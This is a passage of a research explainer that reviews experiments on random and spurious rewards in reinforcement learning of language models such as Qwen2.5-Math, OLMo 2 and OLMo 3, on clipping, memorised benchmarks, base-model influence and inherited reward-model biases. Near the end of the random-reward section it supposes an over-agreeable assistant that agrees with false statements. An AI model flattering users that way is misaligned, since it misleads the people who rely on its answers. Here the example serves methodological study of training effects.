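is the effect of using reward *r*₁ instead of *r*₀ on that base model, with the same algorithm, prompts and length of training. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the effect of ground-truth rewards was 29.1 points compared with no training, 15.3 compared with a format-only reward and 7.7 compared with a random one. All three numbers are valid answers to different questions. None is the share of the behaviour that came from the reward, which would take further assumptions to calculate.

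Sampling and the order of the data can send two runs with the same reward in different directions, so a single run with each reward can't separate the reward's effect from chance. With five runs in one condition and four in the other, as in one of Jose and Stastny's comparisons, a permutation test can give a *p*-value as low as 0.008 if the two sets of scores don't overlap. With three runs per condition, even scores that don't overlap give a two-sided *p*-value of 0.1.

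When a behaviour appears under every reward, it may come from an incentive the rewards share rather than from the base model. Ground-truth, majority-vote, wrong-answer and format-only rewards all favour responses that contain a recognisable final answer, so a model that states its answers more clearly after training on each of them may have learned to do so from the rewards. Adding a random reward helps test this, because it doesn't favour such responses. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al.) recommends spurious-reward baselines as diagnostic controls. Even if the behaviour also appears under a random reward, it could come from the training prompts or the optimiser, which are the same in every run.

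The length of training can also change the conclusion. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, code use rose over the first 15 steps under both informative and uninformative rewards, so someone who stopped there might have concluded that the reward made no difference to it. By step 150, code use had fallen below its starting rate under the ground-truth reward but remained above it under the other four rewards. The reward therefore determined whether code stayed common, although the base model explains why it was common at the start.

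## Why can random rewards improve a model, and does that spoil them as a control?

If a fair coin toss decides whether each output gets a reward, correct and incorrect outputs earn rewards equally often. Replacing the answer key would not change the training run. *Probe with Participation Trophies* proves this for any run in which nothing else, such as the choice of prompts or the stopping rule, uses the answer key. Yet Shao and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points using random rewards.

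With random rewards, the gradient also averages to zero over all possible coin tosses, provided clipping does not change this. Suppose GRPO samples four outputs to a question and the coin gives them rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0. Their advantages are +1, −1, +1 and −1. The coin was equally likely to give 0, 1, 0 and 1, which would have reversed every advantage and so the whole update.

Even so, average behaviour can change. Suppose a model shows a behaviour 10% of the time, and a random update moves its log-odds up or down by 1 nat with equal chance. The rate becomes either 23.2% or 3.9%, which averages 13.6%. With the same update, a behaviour that starts at 90% would fall to an average of 86.4%. *Probe with Participation Trophies* gives a general version for small steps, in which the average change, positive or negative, depends on how widely the updates vary and how sharply the behaviour curves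 as the parameters move. The spread of the updates depends on which outputs the model writes, and therefore on the model and the prompts. The optimiser also rescales each gradient using earlier ones, so its steps need not average to zero.

This shows that random rewards can change accuracy, but it doesn't explain why they would raise it by 20 points in one model and lower it in another. Researchers have proposed several explanations but disagree about nearly all of them.

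### Clipping

Shao and colleagues suggested that GRPO's clipping rule causes the improvement. GRPO compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model sampled it. With a limit of 20%, a positive advantage stops pushing a token up once its probability exceeds 1.2 times the old value, and a negative advantage stops pushing it down below 0.8 times the old value. A token that started at 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012, but one that started at 0.9 can never reach it, because the limit would be 1.08 and a probability can't exceed 1.

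Under random rewards, this difference can produce a consistent push. Once a token's probability rises past its upper limit, positive advantages no longer raise it but negative ones still lower it, so the average push is downward. Once it falls past its lower limit, the average push is upward. A token with a starting probability of 0.5 can reach both limits, at 0.6 and 0.4. A token that starts at 0.9 can reach only the lower one, so clipping can only push it up. Over many updates, the model would become even more likely to write what it already tended to write. That would fit the rise in code use under random rewards, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in most of its answers before training.

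Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that this effect is too weak to teach the model anything. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with the same settings as Shao and colleagues, and found that clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens and never more than 0.2%. They also derived a bound showing that, with these settings, the unclipped part of the training objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

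A ratio of 17 doesn't rule out an effect from clipping, because the bound compares sizes but not directions. The unclipped part is large but averages to zero, while a small push in a constant direction accumulates. Over 1,000 updates, random steps of size 17 typically add up to about 540, whereas steps of size 1 in the same direction add up to 1,000. Clipping's push is unlikely to be that consistent, however.

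The training runs are better evidence. Accuracy on MATH-500 often rose when Chen and colleagues switched clipping off and sometimes fell when they left it on. If clipping caused the gains, the opposite should have happened. Shao and colleagues had also seen occasional high-scoring runs without clipping. In an early set of experiments for *Probe with Participation Trophies*, none of the 55 runs reached the clipping limits, yet five of the 15 runs with random rewards and groups of four outputs gained more than 10 points. Clipping is therefore not necessary for a gain, although it may still contribute to some.

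Clipping did clearly affect the variety of the model's outputs. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Their theory predicts that, without clipping, the change in entropy depends on how uneven the model's probabilities are. For a model choosing between two options, a small random update lowers entropy on average if the more likely option has a probability below about 0.82, and raises it otherwise.

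Some researchers have proposed that lower entropy causes the gains, because a more confident model gives unlikely answers less often. But accuracy rose in some runs where entropy increased, and accuracy did not rise when Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a harder set of past AIME problems. They conclude that becoming more confident helps only when the answers the model gives most often are already right.

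### Do stronger models gain more?

Chen and colleagues' own explanation starts from the number of correct outputs in a group. If *n* of *G* outputs are correct, a perfect reward would give the correct ones a combined advantage, before dividing by the standard deviation, of

n(G − n)/G

Random rewards divert some credit from correct outputs to incorrect ones, a loss that Chen and colleagues call "damage". They show that the average damage is n(G − n)/G when n of the G outputs in a group are correct. For a group of 16, it is 4 when 8 outputs are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. They argue that a model that is usually right therefore suffers less damage and is more likely to improve.

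The formula supports only part of that argument. The average damage equals the entire advantage that a perfect reward would have given, so on average random rewards give correct outputs no advantage, however strong the model is. The damage shrinks at high accuracy because a perfect reward would have given a smaller advantage there. It shrinks equally at low accuracy, so the damage is the same for a model with two correct outputs in 16 as for one with 14. The formula does explain why accuracy fluctuates less in strong models, since the variance of the damage is greatest when half the outputs are correct. Chen and colleagues observed smoother training in models that started near 70% than in ones that started near 50%.

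Their experiments fit the prediction better than their theory does. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, improved about as much under random rewards as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, although ordinary Llama models had got worse. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve as much. But these models differed in other ways besides strength, including their training data. A later experiment also shows that random rewards can badly damage a model that starts at 86%.

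### Memorised test questions

*Reasoning or Memorization?* argues that Qwen2.5 had seen many of the test problems in pretraining, so random rewards only helped it retrieve answers it had memorised. To test this, the researchers gave each model the start of a problem and let it continue. If the model reproduced the rest word for word, it had probably seen the problem before. They also checked whether the continuation contained the right answer, even though the model had only part of the question.

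| Model and test set | Completed the problem exactly, given the first 60% | Completed it exactly, given the first 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 39.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 21.2% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AMC | 42.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

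Given 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also produced the right answer 53.6% of the time, compared with 2.4% for Llama. The last two test sets serve as a control because they appeared after Qwen2.5. If Qwen were merely good at guessing how mathematics problems end, it should have completed some of those too. The results are therefore strong evidence that it had memorised much of MATH-500.

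Whether memorisation explains the gains is harder to establish. As the previous section noted, only accurate rewards brought steady improvement on newly generated arithmetic, and the researchers conclude that contamination, and not mathematical strength, is what makes random rewards work. But the new problems differed from MATH-500 in more than novelty. They were expressions with five or ten operations and answers such as 8586.00036544592, with nothing to interpret and little choice of method. The model almost never got such an answer exactly right, so the researchers replaced the usual right-or-wrong reward with a graded one:

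reward = 1 − 0.5 · min(error, 1) − 0.5 · min(relative error, 1)

where the error is the distance from the true answer and the relative error is that distance divided by the size of the true answer. The accurate reward therefore gave the model credit for near misses, while the random reward was still a coin toss. Some of the difference between them may come from this extra detail. A fairer test would use new word problems in the style of MATH-500 and a right-or-wrong reward in every condition.

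The proposed link between memorisation and random rewards also depends on clipping. *Reasoning or Memorization?* suggests that memorised answers consist of high-probability tokens, which clipping makes more likely, while the tokens in a long calculation have probabilities near 0.5, which clipping holds in place. Chen and colleagues' gains without clipping count against this explanation, even if the model had memorised the answers. Their results with a distilled Llama model don't rule out memorisation, since they report signs of contamination on MATH-500 in both the model it was built from and the one it learned from.

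*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan and colleagues, 2026), as summarised in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, looked for memorised answers inside the model. It used activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another to find out which parts affect the answer. Yan and colleagues argue that the middle layers retrieve memorised answers and later layers adapt to those answers. They also found smaller gains on LiveMathBench, which they tentatively attribute to better formatting or to abilities the model was not using, so even they do not attribute all of the improvement to memory.

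*Probe with Participation Trophies* provides the clearest evidence of gains without memorised answers. The researchers generated 1,000 new arithmetic word problems, then trained OLMo 2 on 800 of them and tested it on the other 200. They used a checkpoint from five billion tokens into mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on a smaller and more carefully chosen mixture of text. Random rewards raised its accuracy from 13.5% to an average of 40.3% over eight runs. The model could not have memorised the answers because the problems were new. But the mid-training mixture included similar word problems, so the model had practised this kind of problem, and using new ones did not remove the influence of familiar methods.

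### Starting scores that are too low

Some of the improvement may reflect an underestimate of the starting model's ability. A chat template is a fixed layout that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. Qwen's base models did not learn this layout in pretraining, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that using it substantially lowered their accuracy on MATH-500. The researchers therefore added the score without a template as a second baseline. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning then looked like a return to the accuracy it could already reach without the template.

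The measured gain from training can depend a lot on the baseline prompt, as Shao and colleagues' test with Latin placeholder text shows. The untrained model scored 68.8% with the placeholder text, and the model trained on random rewards scored 70.8% with its default prompt. That gain of only 2 points could easily be due to chance. Measured from the same baseline, the gain from ground-truth rewards shrinks from 29.1 points to 9.7 but remains clear. This comparison may slightly understate the gains from training, because the placeholder text might have improved the trained models as well.

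A low starting score helps to explain what the model learned, but not how random rewards led it to learn that. The model behaved differently under the default prompt after training. If it learned to handle an unfamiliar layout, something in the random updates must have favoured that change.

The rule for finding the final answer can distort scores in a similar way. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, the main scoring program could take a number from anywhere in the output. Some untrained models answered the question and then began answering another one they had invented, so the program sometimes scored the wrong number. A second rule ignored everything after the next "Question:". Under this rule, OLMo 2's score at the end of its main pretraining stage rose from 2.5% to 41.5%, while its score five billion tokens later barely changed, from 13.5% to 14.5%. The later checkpoint therefore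 scored higher than the earlier one under the main rule but much lower under the second.

The same problem affects the trained models. Of 96 random-reward runs from mid-training checkpoints, 15 ended with at least 50% accuracy under the main rule. When the researchers required answers in the format the prompt had asked for, all 15 fell below 50%, and 11 scored zero. Many of the rejected answers were correct but in the wrong place. Neither rule measures mathematical ability on its own, so reporting only one score can make a change in layout look like a change in skill, or hide a real change in skill.

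### The same outputs and rewards in two models

Differences between models are hard to interpret when each model trains on its own outputs, because a better model produces better outputs for the reward to reinforce. *Probe with Participation Trophies* removes this difference by training both models on the same outputs. It uses the two OLMo 2 checkpoints just described, one from the end of main pretraining and one from five billion tokens into mid-training. Each checkpoint wrote four responses to each of 500 problems, and both then trained on each set of responses with the same coin tosses. The experiment ran 16 times with different responses and tosses, always without clipping.

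| Who wrote the responses | Who trained on them | Accuracy before | Average gain, in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

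Within each pair of rows, both checkpoints were trained on the same correct answers, mistakes and accidental rewards, so the quality of the responses cannot explain why the mid-training checkpoint gained more. The researchers conclude that the state of the model being trained matters too. They use "reachability" to mean how much a given kind of training can improve a model, on average, within a fixed budget.

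The best runs scored far higher than the typical ones. When the mid-training checkpoint learned from the pretraining checkpoint's responses, one run reached 80.0%, but the median run ended at 11.5%, below its starting score of 13.5%. Without the best run, the average gain falls from 4.5 points to 0.4. The results were more consistent when the mid-training checkpoint learned from its own responses. Six of those 16 runs gained more than 10 points, and the median run ended at 19%.

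The statistical evidence is limited. The researchers planned six tests in advance, and only one was significant after correcting for the number of tests. It showed that the mid-training checkpoint's accuracy changed more, in either direction, than the pretraining checkpoint's when both learned from the pretraining checkpoint's responses. None of the tests for greater improvement was significant. Under the alternative scoring rule, the pretraining checkpoint starts at 41.5% and gets worse on average, while the mid-training checkpoint starts at 14.5% and rises to about 39%. The two models still respond differently under this rule, but it is no longer true that the pretraining checkpoint hardly responds.

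A larger set of runs used 37 checkpoints of OLMo 2, with each checkpoint now training on its own outputs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* describes three stages. Early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards help. By the end of pretraining, correct rewards raise accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by only 4.3. Then, in mid-training, random rewards can also produce large gains. A checkpoint's accuracy before this training didn't predict how much it would gain. Two early checkpoints both started at 3.5%, but correct rewards brought one to an average of 5.3% and the other to 31.1%.

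The evidence for the first two stages is fairly good, but the third is less stable than the word "stage" suggests. The average gain from random rewards was 26.8 points at the first mid-training checkpoint and −11.8 points at another only eight billion tokens later. The average gain exceeded 10 points at three of the 12 mid-training checkpoints. Across all 96 runs from those checkpoints, average accuracy rose from 18.5% to 22.2%. Plotting only the best run at each checkpoint makes this small and highly variable gain look like a sudden new ability.

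Results from a second task support the same point. The model had to use a list of facts to say where invented people lived, which sometimes required combining two facts. The first mid-training checkpoint scored 55.0% before random-reward training. The best of eight random-reward runs reached 81.0%, but the average fell to 18.2%.

Choosing the best run also brings back information about the correct answers, which random rewards were supposed to exclude. Researchers can only identify the best run by checking answers, and choosing one of eight runs can convey up to three bits of information about the answer key. That can be enough to separate a ruined model from an excellent one. A best score shows that a run can reach that level, but anyone who deploys the selected model has used correctness as a signal.

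### Prompts

The training prompts are the remaining source of information in a random-reward run. *Probe with Participation Trophies* varied these prompts when training OLMo 2's final mid-training checkpoint, which scored 20.5% beforehand. Four of the five kinds of prompt included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and the fifth contained only random tokens. Every run was tested on the same set of word problems.

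| Training input | Runs | Average final accuracy | Gained more than 10 points | Ended at 5% or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 32 | 14.0% | 3 | 15 |
| Problems with the words shuffled | 16 | 15.6% | 2 | 6 |
| Unrelated general-knowledge questions | 16 | 23.3% | 2 | 1 |
| Random tokens with the mathematics instruction | 32 | 17.5% | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens only | 32 | 20.4% | 0 | 0 |

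The model could gain a lot without real mathematics problems, and training on real problems produced the most collapses. With random tokens and the instruction, half of the runs moved more than 10 points up or down, while no run moved that much without the instruction. The instruction seems to determine how much random training changes the model's mathematics, but there is no good evidence that it makes the average change positive. The instruction was also not the only difference between the two kinds of random input, because the researchers removed digits and words such as "solve" from the version without it.

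Clay and colleagues compared narrow and broad sets of ordinary prompts. Random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B when it was trained on 100 mathematics prompts, but helped little when it was trained on 10,000 chat prompts. The model's entropy stayed low with the narrow set, but jumped at the first step with the broad set and remained high.

They then tried both kinds of prompt set on OLMo 3. The broad set contained 10,000 prompts, split equally among mathematics, programming and following instructions. The supervised fine-tuned version of the model showed a sharp rise in entropy after about 400 steps. At the same time, its scores collapsed on GSM8K, MMLU (a test of general academic knowledge) and IFEval (a test of following instructions).

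The narrow set of 100 mathematics prompts had a very different effect, with the damage mostly confined to mathematics. GSM8K dropped from 86% to about 32% by step 400, while MMLU went from about 65% to 62% and IFEval from about 79% to 77%. Entropy fell slightly. Training on a narrow set of mathematics prompts was therefore followed by better mathematics scores in Qwen and much worse ones in OLMo 3.

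Clay and colleagues give the same explanation for both results. A model samples its likely responses most often, so random rewards reinforce them most often, and repeating a few prompts concentrates the model on whatever it already prefers. This raises accuracy if those responses are right and lowers it if they are wrong. But the explanation is incomplete, because a method that subtracts the group's average reward penalises likely responses just as often as it reinforces them. It also does not easily account for the result for OLMo 3. A model that answers 86% of GSM8K problems correctly already prefers the right answer to most of them, so concentrating on its preferences should have preserved that score. OLMo 3 may have been less accurate on the 100 training prompts, and reporting its accuracy on them would help test the explanation.

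Chen and colleagues' claim that stronger models gain more also does not easily explain this result. Across these studies, the model and the prompts clearly affect how much random rewards change accuracy, but no explanation yet reliably predicts whether accuracy will rise or fall. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved in experiments by several groups, which suggests a consistent upward effect as well as random variation. Its poor formatting, memorised answers and preference for code each give it an easy way to improve, so each could turn random variation into higher accuracy. OLMo 2's results look more like random drift that occasionally leads to higher accuracy.

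### When a random reward is a fair baseline

Random rewards can still serve as a control for one question, which is whether the information in the real reward mattered. They contain none of that information, whatever the mechanism behind their effects. A gain under random rewards correctly reduces the difference between real and random rewards, because that part of the improvement didn't require the information.

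However, training on a random reward can itself change a model, so it is not equivalent to no training. Two mid-training checkpoints from *Probe with Participation Trophies* illustrate the problem.

| Tokens into mid-training | Before training | Random rewards, average | Correct rewards, average | Correct minus before | Correct minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 13.5% | 40.3% | 99.4% | 85.9 points | 59.1 points |
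| 13 billion | 19.0% | 7.3% | 99.4% | 80.4 points | 92.1 points |

Both checkpoints reached the same accuracy with correct rewards, and their gains over the untrained models were similar. But the gap between correct and random rewards grew from 59 points to 92, mainly because random rewards helped the first checkpoint and harmed the second. Someone who reported only the last column might therefore wrongly conclude that the second model had learned much more from the answer key. Reporting the untrained score alongside both trained scores avoids this mistake. The comparison is also slightly imperfect, because only the random-reward runs included an extra term in the training objective.

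The damage can happen quickly. In a smaller experiment, the researchers used correct rewards for 50 steps and random ones for the next 450. One run had reached 90.5% by step 100 but ended at 3.0%. If a control can erase what the model has learned, a useless reward may look valuable merely because it does less harm than the control. A constant reward or the untrained model is then a better comparison.

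When random rewards do raise accuracy, the gain measures how much this kind of training can draw out of a model without feedback about correctness. That is a property of the model together with the prompts, the optimiser and the scoring rule. It does not show that the model already had the ability in a usable form, and it does not distinguish a memorised answer from a better layout or a sounder method. Each of those possibilities needs its own check:

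- **New test problems.** These should resemble the original test in style and difficulty, so that novelty is the main difference.
- **A fair starting score.** The untrained model should be tested with and without the chat template, and with more than one rule for finding the answer. The trained models need the same treatment.
- **Many runs.** If none of eight runs improves, the true rate of improvement could still be as high as 37%. With 32 runs, the limit falls to 11%.
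- **A stopping point chosen in advance.** Gains often disappear. In one run on general-knowledge questions, accuracy reached 86.0% at step 300 and ended at 22.5%.
- **Several base models.** A gain in Qwen2.5-Math-7B says little about OLMo 3, where similar training caused severe damage.
- **Runs without clipping.** If a gain survives, clipping was not necessary for it. These runs need monitoring, because they can become unstable. Without clipping, Chen and colleagues' R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then lost accuracy sharply when its gradients exploded around step 150.

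Almost all of this evidence comes from tasks with correct answers, but repeated runs are needed at least as much for behaviours such as flattery or refusal. Suppose the over-agreeable assistant, which agreed with 30% of false statements before training, agrees with 50% after one run on random rewards. The base model may have a tendency that training reliably strengthens, or the run may have drifted towards agreement by chance. If ten more runs on random rewards end at rates scattered between 10% and 60%, drift is the better explanation. A single run with the real reward that ended at 50% would then be no evidence that the reward had encouraged agreement.

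## Does the same training give the same behaviour in different base models?

Random rewards raised accuracy in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and badly damaged OLMo 3, so a finding about one base model may not hold for another. Researchers measure the base model's influence by giving several base models the same training and comparing the results. The training probably determined the behaviour if the trained models resemble each other, whereas the base model probably did if each still resembles its own starting point.

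The comparison is more informative when the training varies too. In the simplest version, one copy of each base model, A and B, goes through training 1 and another copy goes through training 2, which produces four trained models. Comparing two models with the same base but different training shows how much of the base model's behaviour survives, while comparing two with the same training but different bases shows how far training makes models alike. The four models can also reveal an interaction, where switching from training 1 to training 2 affects A and B differently.

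Whether two models have become alike can depend on whether we compare them in probabilities or in log-odds. Suppose one base model agrees with false statements 10% of the time and another 50%, and the same reward adds 2 nats to the log-odds of agreement in both. The rates rise to 45% and 88%, so the gap grows slightly, from 40 percentage points to 43. If the reward adds 6 nats, the rates become 98% and 99.8%, and the gap almost disappears. The gap in log-odds is 2.2 before training and in both cases after it, so a strong reward can make two models behave alike without removing the difference that came from their base models.

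### The same reward gives different feedback

In reinforcement learning, two models trained with the same reward function can get different feedback, because each is scored on its own rollouts. Suppose two models train with GRPO on the same questions, using groups of 16 rollouts. One answers correctly 30% of the time and the other 0.1% of the time. Out of 1,000 groups, about 997 of the first model's will contain both right and wrong answers, compared with about 16 of the second's, so the second model gets far less information from the same reward.

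*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports that, in a small artificial world, an agent kept its starting preferences when fewer than about 35 groups contained a success. With more, the agent discovered the rewarded action and used it under other rules too. The threshold is specific to that world and training recipe, and a formula fitted to the runs failed to predict results at lower learning rates or for new model sizes. Even so, two models could end up behaving differently because one had more successes to learn from, rather than because the other's preferences were harder to change.

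Training software can add to the difference. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, trained two models on logic puzzles using DAPO, which looks for groups with mixed scores. When they found too few, they duplicated the usable samples to fill the batch. A model that rarely succeeded therefore trained on more repeated examples, even though the nominal settings were the same. Reporting the number of mixed groups for each model would show this. Researchers can also train both models on one shared set of responses, as in the OLMo 2 experiment in the previous section, but then at least one model learns from text it did not generate.

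### Exchanging the training data

Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because every model is trained on the same example answers. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used it to study cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement also found in people. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the instruction dataset normally used with each, Tulu-2 and Flan respectively. They trained each model on both datasets, a design they call cross-tuning, and repeated every combination with three random seeds.

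They measured 32 biases by comparing answers to a neutral prompt with answers to one designed to trigger the bias. For anchoring, for example, the neutral prompt asks what share of a budget to allocate, and the other first asks whether the share should be above 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1. A positive score indicates the bias usually seen in people, and zero indicates no systematic effect.

The researchers then checked whether the trained models, compared on their 32 scores, grouped better by base model or by dataset. They used the silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher when models are closer to their own group than to the other. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by dataset 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. Six fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, trained by other developers on Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, also grouped by base model. Itzhak and colleagues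 conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases.

A silhouette score of 0.104 is still low, and not all of the individual biases follow the base model. The table shows four of these biases, averaged over the three seeds.

| Bias | OLMo on Tulu-2 | OLMo on Flan | T5 on Tulu-2 | T5 on Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
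| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Halo effect | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

The framing effect and belief bias depend mostly on the base model. Loss aversion depends on the dataset, and all six runs trained on Tulu-2 showed more of it than all six trained on Flan. The halo effect seems to depend on the combination of base model and dataset, since training on Tulu-2 instead of Flan raised it in OLMo and lowered it in T5. With 32 biases, a few such patterns will arise by chance, so none of these results is strong evidence on its own.

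Measured by the distance between their averaged sets of 32 scores, the two versions of OLMo are 0.93 apart and the two versions of T5 are 0.74 apart. The two models trained on Tulu-2 are 0.98 apart, and the two trained on Flan are 0.91 apart. Overall, models that share a base model are therefore somewhat more alike than models that share a dataset, although the two OLMo versions differ slightly more than the two Flan-trained models do.

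Chance also has a large effect on individual scores. In three runs that differed only in random seed, OLMo trained on Tulu-2 scored −0.03, −0.68 and 0.10 for negativity bias. With only one run per combination, a researcher could easily have mistaken such a difference for an effect of the data or the base model.

None of these models were trained with a reward, so the experiment can't show how strongly a base model's behaviour persists under reward training. But many reinforcement learning runs start from an instruction-tuned model, and the results suggest that such a model can retain biases from pretraining. The same design, including the repeated seeds, can also be used in reinforcement learning experiments.

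### When training makes different models agree

Other behaviours follow the training data much more closely. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on two datasets, then classified the models' answers to 550 questions on contested topics as supportive, neutral or opposed. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, 72% of the relevant examples were neutral. In Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, 67% were supportive.

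Both model families adopted the stance of their training data. Training on WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points.

This need not contradict the cross-tuning results. WildChat and Alpaca contain many answers that take a position on the topics tested, so the models had direct examples to imitate. Tulu-2 and Flan probably contain few examples of anchoring or framing, so the base model would have more influence on the outcome. If that explanation is right, whether the base model or the training data matters more depends on how much information the training data contains about the behaviour.

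Bhatia and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models on two standard sets of human and AI preferences. They describe the resulting changes in stance as minimal, although some reached 20 points or more. The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually took similar positions, so the preferences contained little information about stance. When the researchers constructed pairs with opposite positions, the result depended on the algorithm. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the pairs without a separate reward model, raised support for immigration by 53 points when supportive answers were preferred. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, left it unchanged, which the researchers attribute to its KL penalty. With a smaller penalty, PPO changed the models' stances more.

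*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) came closer to cross-tuning with a reward. The researchers trained each of two instruction-tuned base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on each of two preference datasets with each of two algorithms, DPO and PPO, which produced eight models. Each model then chose what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's cake that the speaker privately rated at one star out of five. From these choices, the researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to being informative, being kind and appearing to strike a particular balance between the two.

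Qwen gave more weight to being informative than Llama did, with both datasets and both algorithms. UltraFeedback, a dataset that emphasises truthfulness and following instructions, raised this weight in both families. HH-RLHF, which emphasises harmlessness, led to more weight on kindness. Each dataset changed both models in the same direction, but the difference between the models mostly remained. One exception was the balance that a model appeared to project, which PPO brought to a similar value in all four of its runs.

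All of the PPO runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM, so they do not compare two rewards. Changing the dataset changed the prompts and the answers used in a preliminary round of fine-tuning, but not the scoring. It is therefore clearer that the difference persisted than what caused it. The difference could come from pretraining or from the companies' own instruction tuning, and one pass through the data may have been too little training to remove it.

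### Reward models with preferences of their own

Another difficulty is that a reward model such as ArmoRM may keep some of its own base model's preferences. Reward models are usually language models that developers have retrained to predict which of two answers people would prefer.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested ten widely used reward models, six built on Meta's Llama 3 (including ArmoRM) and four on Google's Gemma 2. They gave each model 54 versions of a question about the best or worst thing in the world and recorded its score for each one-word answer from a psychological dictionary. The dictionary includes words about agency, the pursuit of individual goals (such as "success"), and words about communion, or relationships with other people (such as "friends").

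The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher for the best thing than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The differences were moderate, about 0.4 standard deviations. Three of the four Gemma models had 27 billion parameters, while no Llama model had more than 8 billion, so size could have contributed to the differences.

#### Tracing the difference

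To find where the reward models' preferences came from, Christian and colleagues examined the underlying language models. They ranked 82 nouns by the log-probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave each as an answer. The same pattern appeared in both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned versions, before reward-model training.

They also compared the models' whole vocabularies, using the formula from the first section in reverse. If training with a KL penalty turns π₀ into π, the reward for an answer equals β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] plus a constant. The log-ratio between any two language models can therefore be treated as the reward that would turn one into the other, even if no such training took place.

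Very rare tokens distort this measure. If one model gives a token a probability of 10⁻¹² and the other 10⁻⁸, the log-ratio is 9.2 nats, although neither model would ever write it. The researchers therefore weighted each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

score(y) = ½[p(y) + q(y)] · [log q(y) − log p(y)]

With the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B as p and Llama 3.2 3B as q, "Freedom" scored highest out of 85,517 tokens as an answer to what the greatest thing ever is. "Love" came second to last, ahead of only a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models tested, from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

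#### How much preference data removes it?

The ten existing reward models differed in more than their base models, so Christian and colleagues trained new ones from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 preferences from the Skywork dataset, the gap in agency and communion between the Gemma and Llama models was widest at the start and narrowed early. It levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing.

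In separate runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 preferences from another dataset, the gap shrank as the amount of data grew, and the researchers estimate that mitigating it took roughly 100,000 preferences. That number is unlikely to hold in general. A third reward model, built on Qwen2.5-3B, favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and it still differed from the other two at the largest amount of data. Two existing reward models still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 preferences, though their developers had used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its preferences.

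These experiments used one-word answers and small models, and the results could differ for other values. But the controlled runs are good evidence that the same preference data can produce different rewards when reward models start from different base models.

#### Why this complicates attribution

Suppose a language model's log-probability is 1 nat higher for "freedom" than for "love", so it outputs "freedom" 73% of the time when these are the only two options. The people who supplied the preferences favour neither word, but the reward model has inherited a slight bias towards "freedom" and scores it 0.2 higher. At β = 0.2, this difference in score adds another nat and raises the rate to 88%. A reward model that scored "love" 0.2 higher would instead lower the rate to 50%.

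An experiment that removed the reward would correctly find that the reward had raised the rate from 73% to 88%. But the increase came from a base model's preferences, not from the people whose judgements the reward should represent. If the language model and the reward model share a base, the same preference may affect the result twice. A learned reward and the base model are therefore not always separate influences. A program that compares an answer with a known solution does not have this particular problem.

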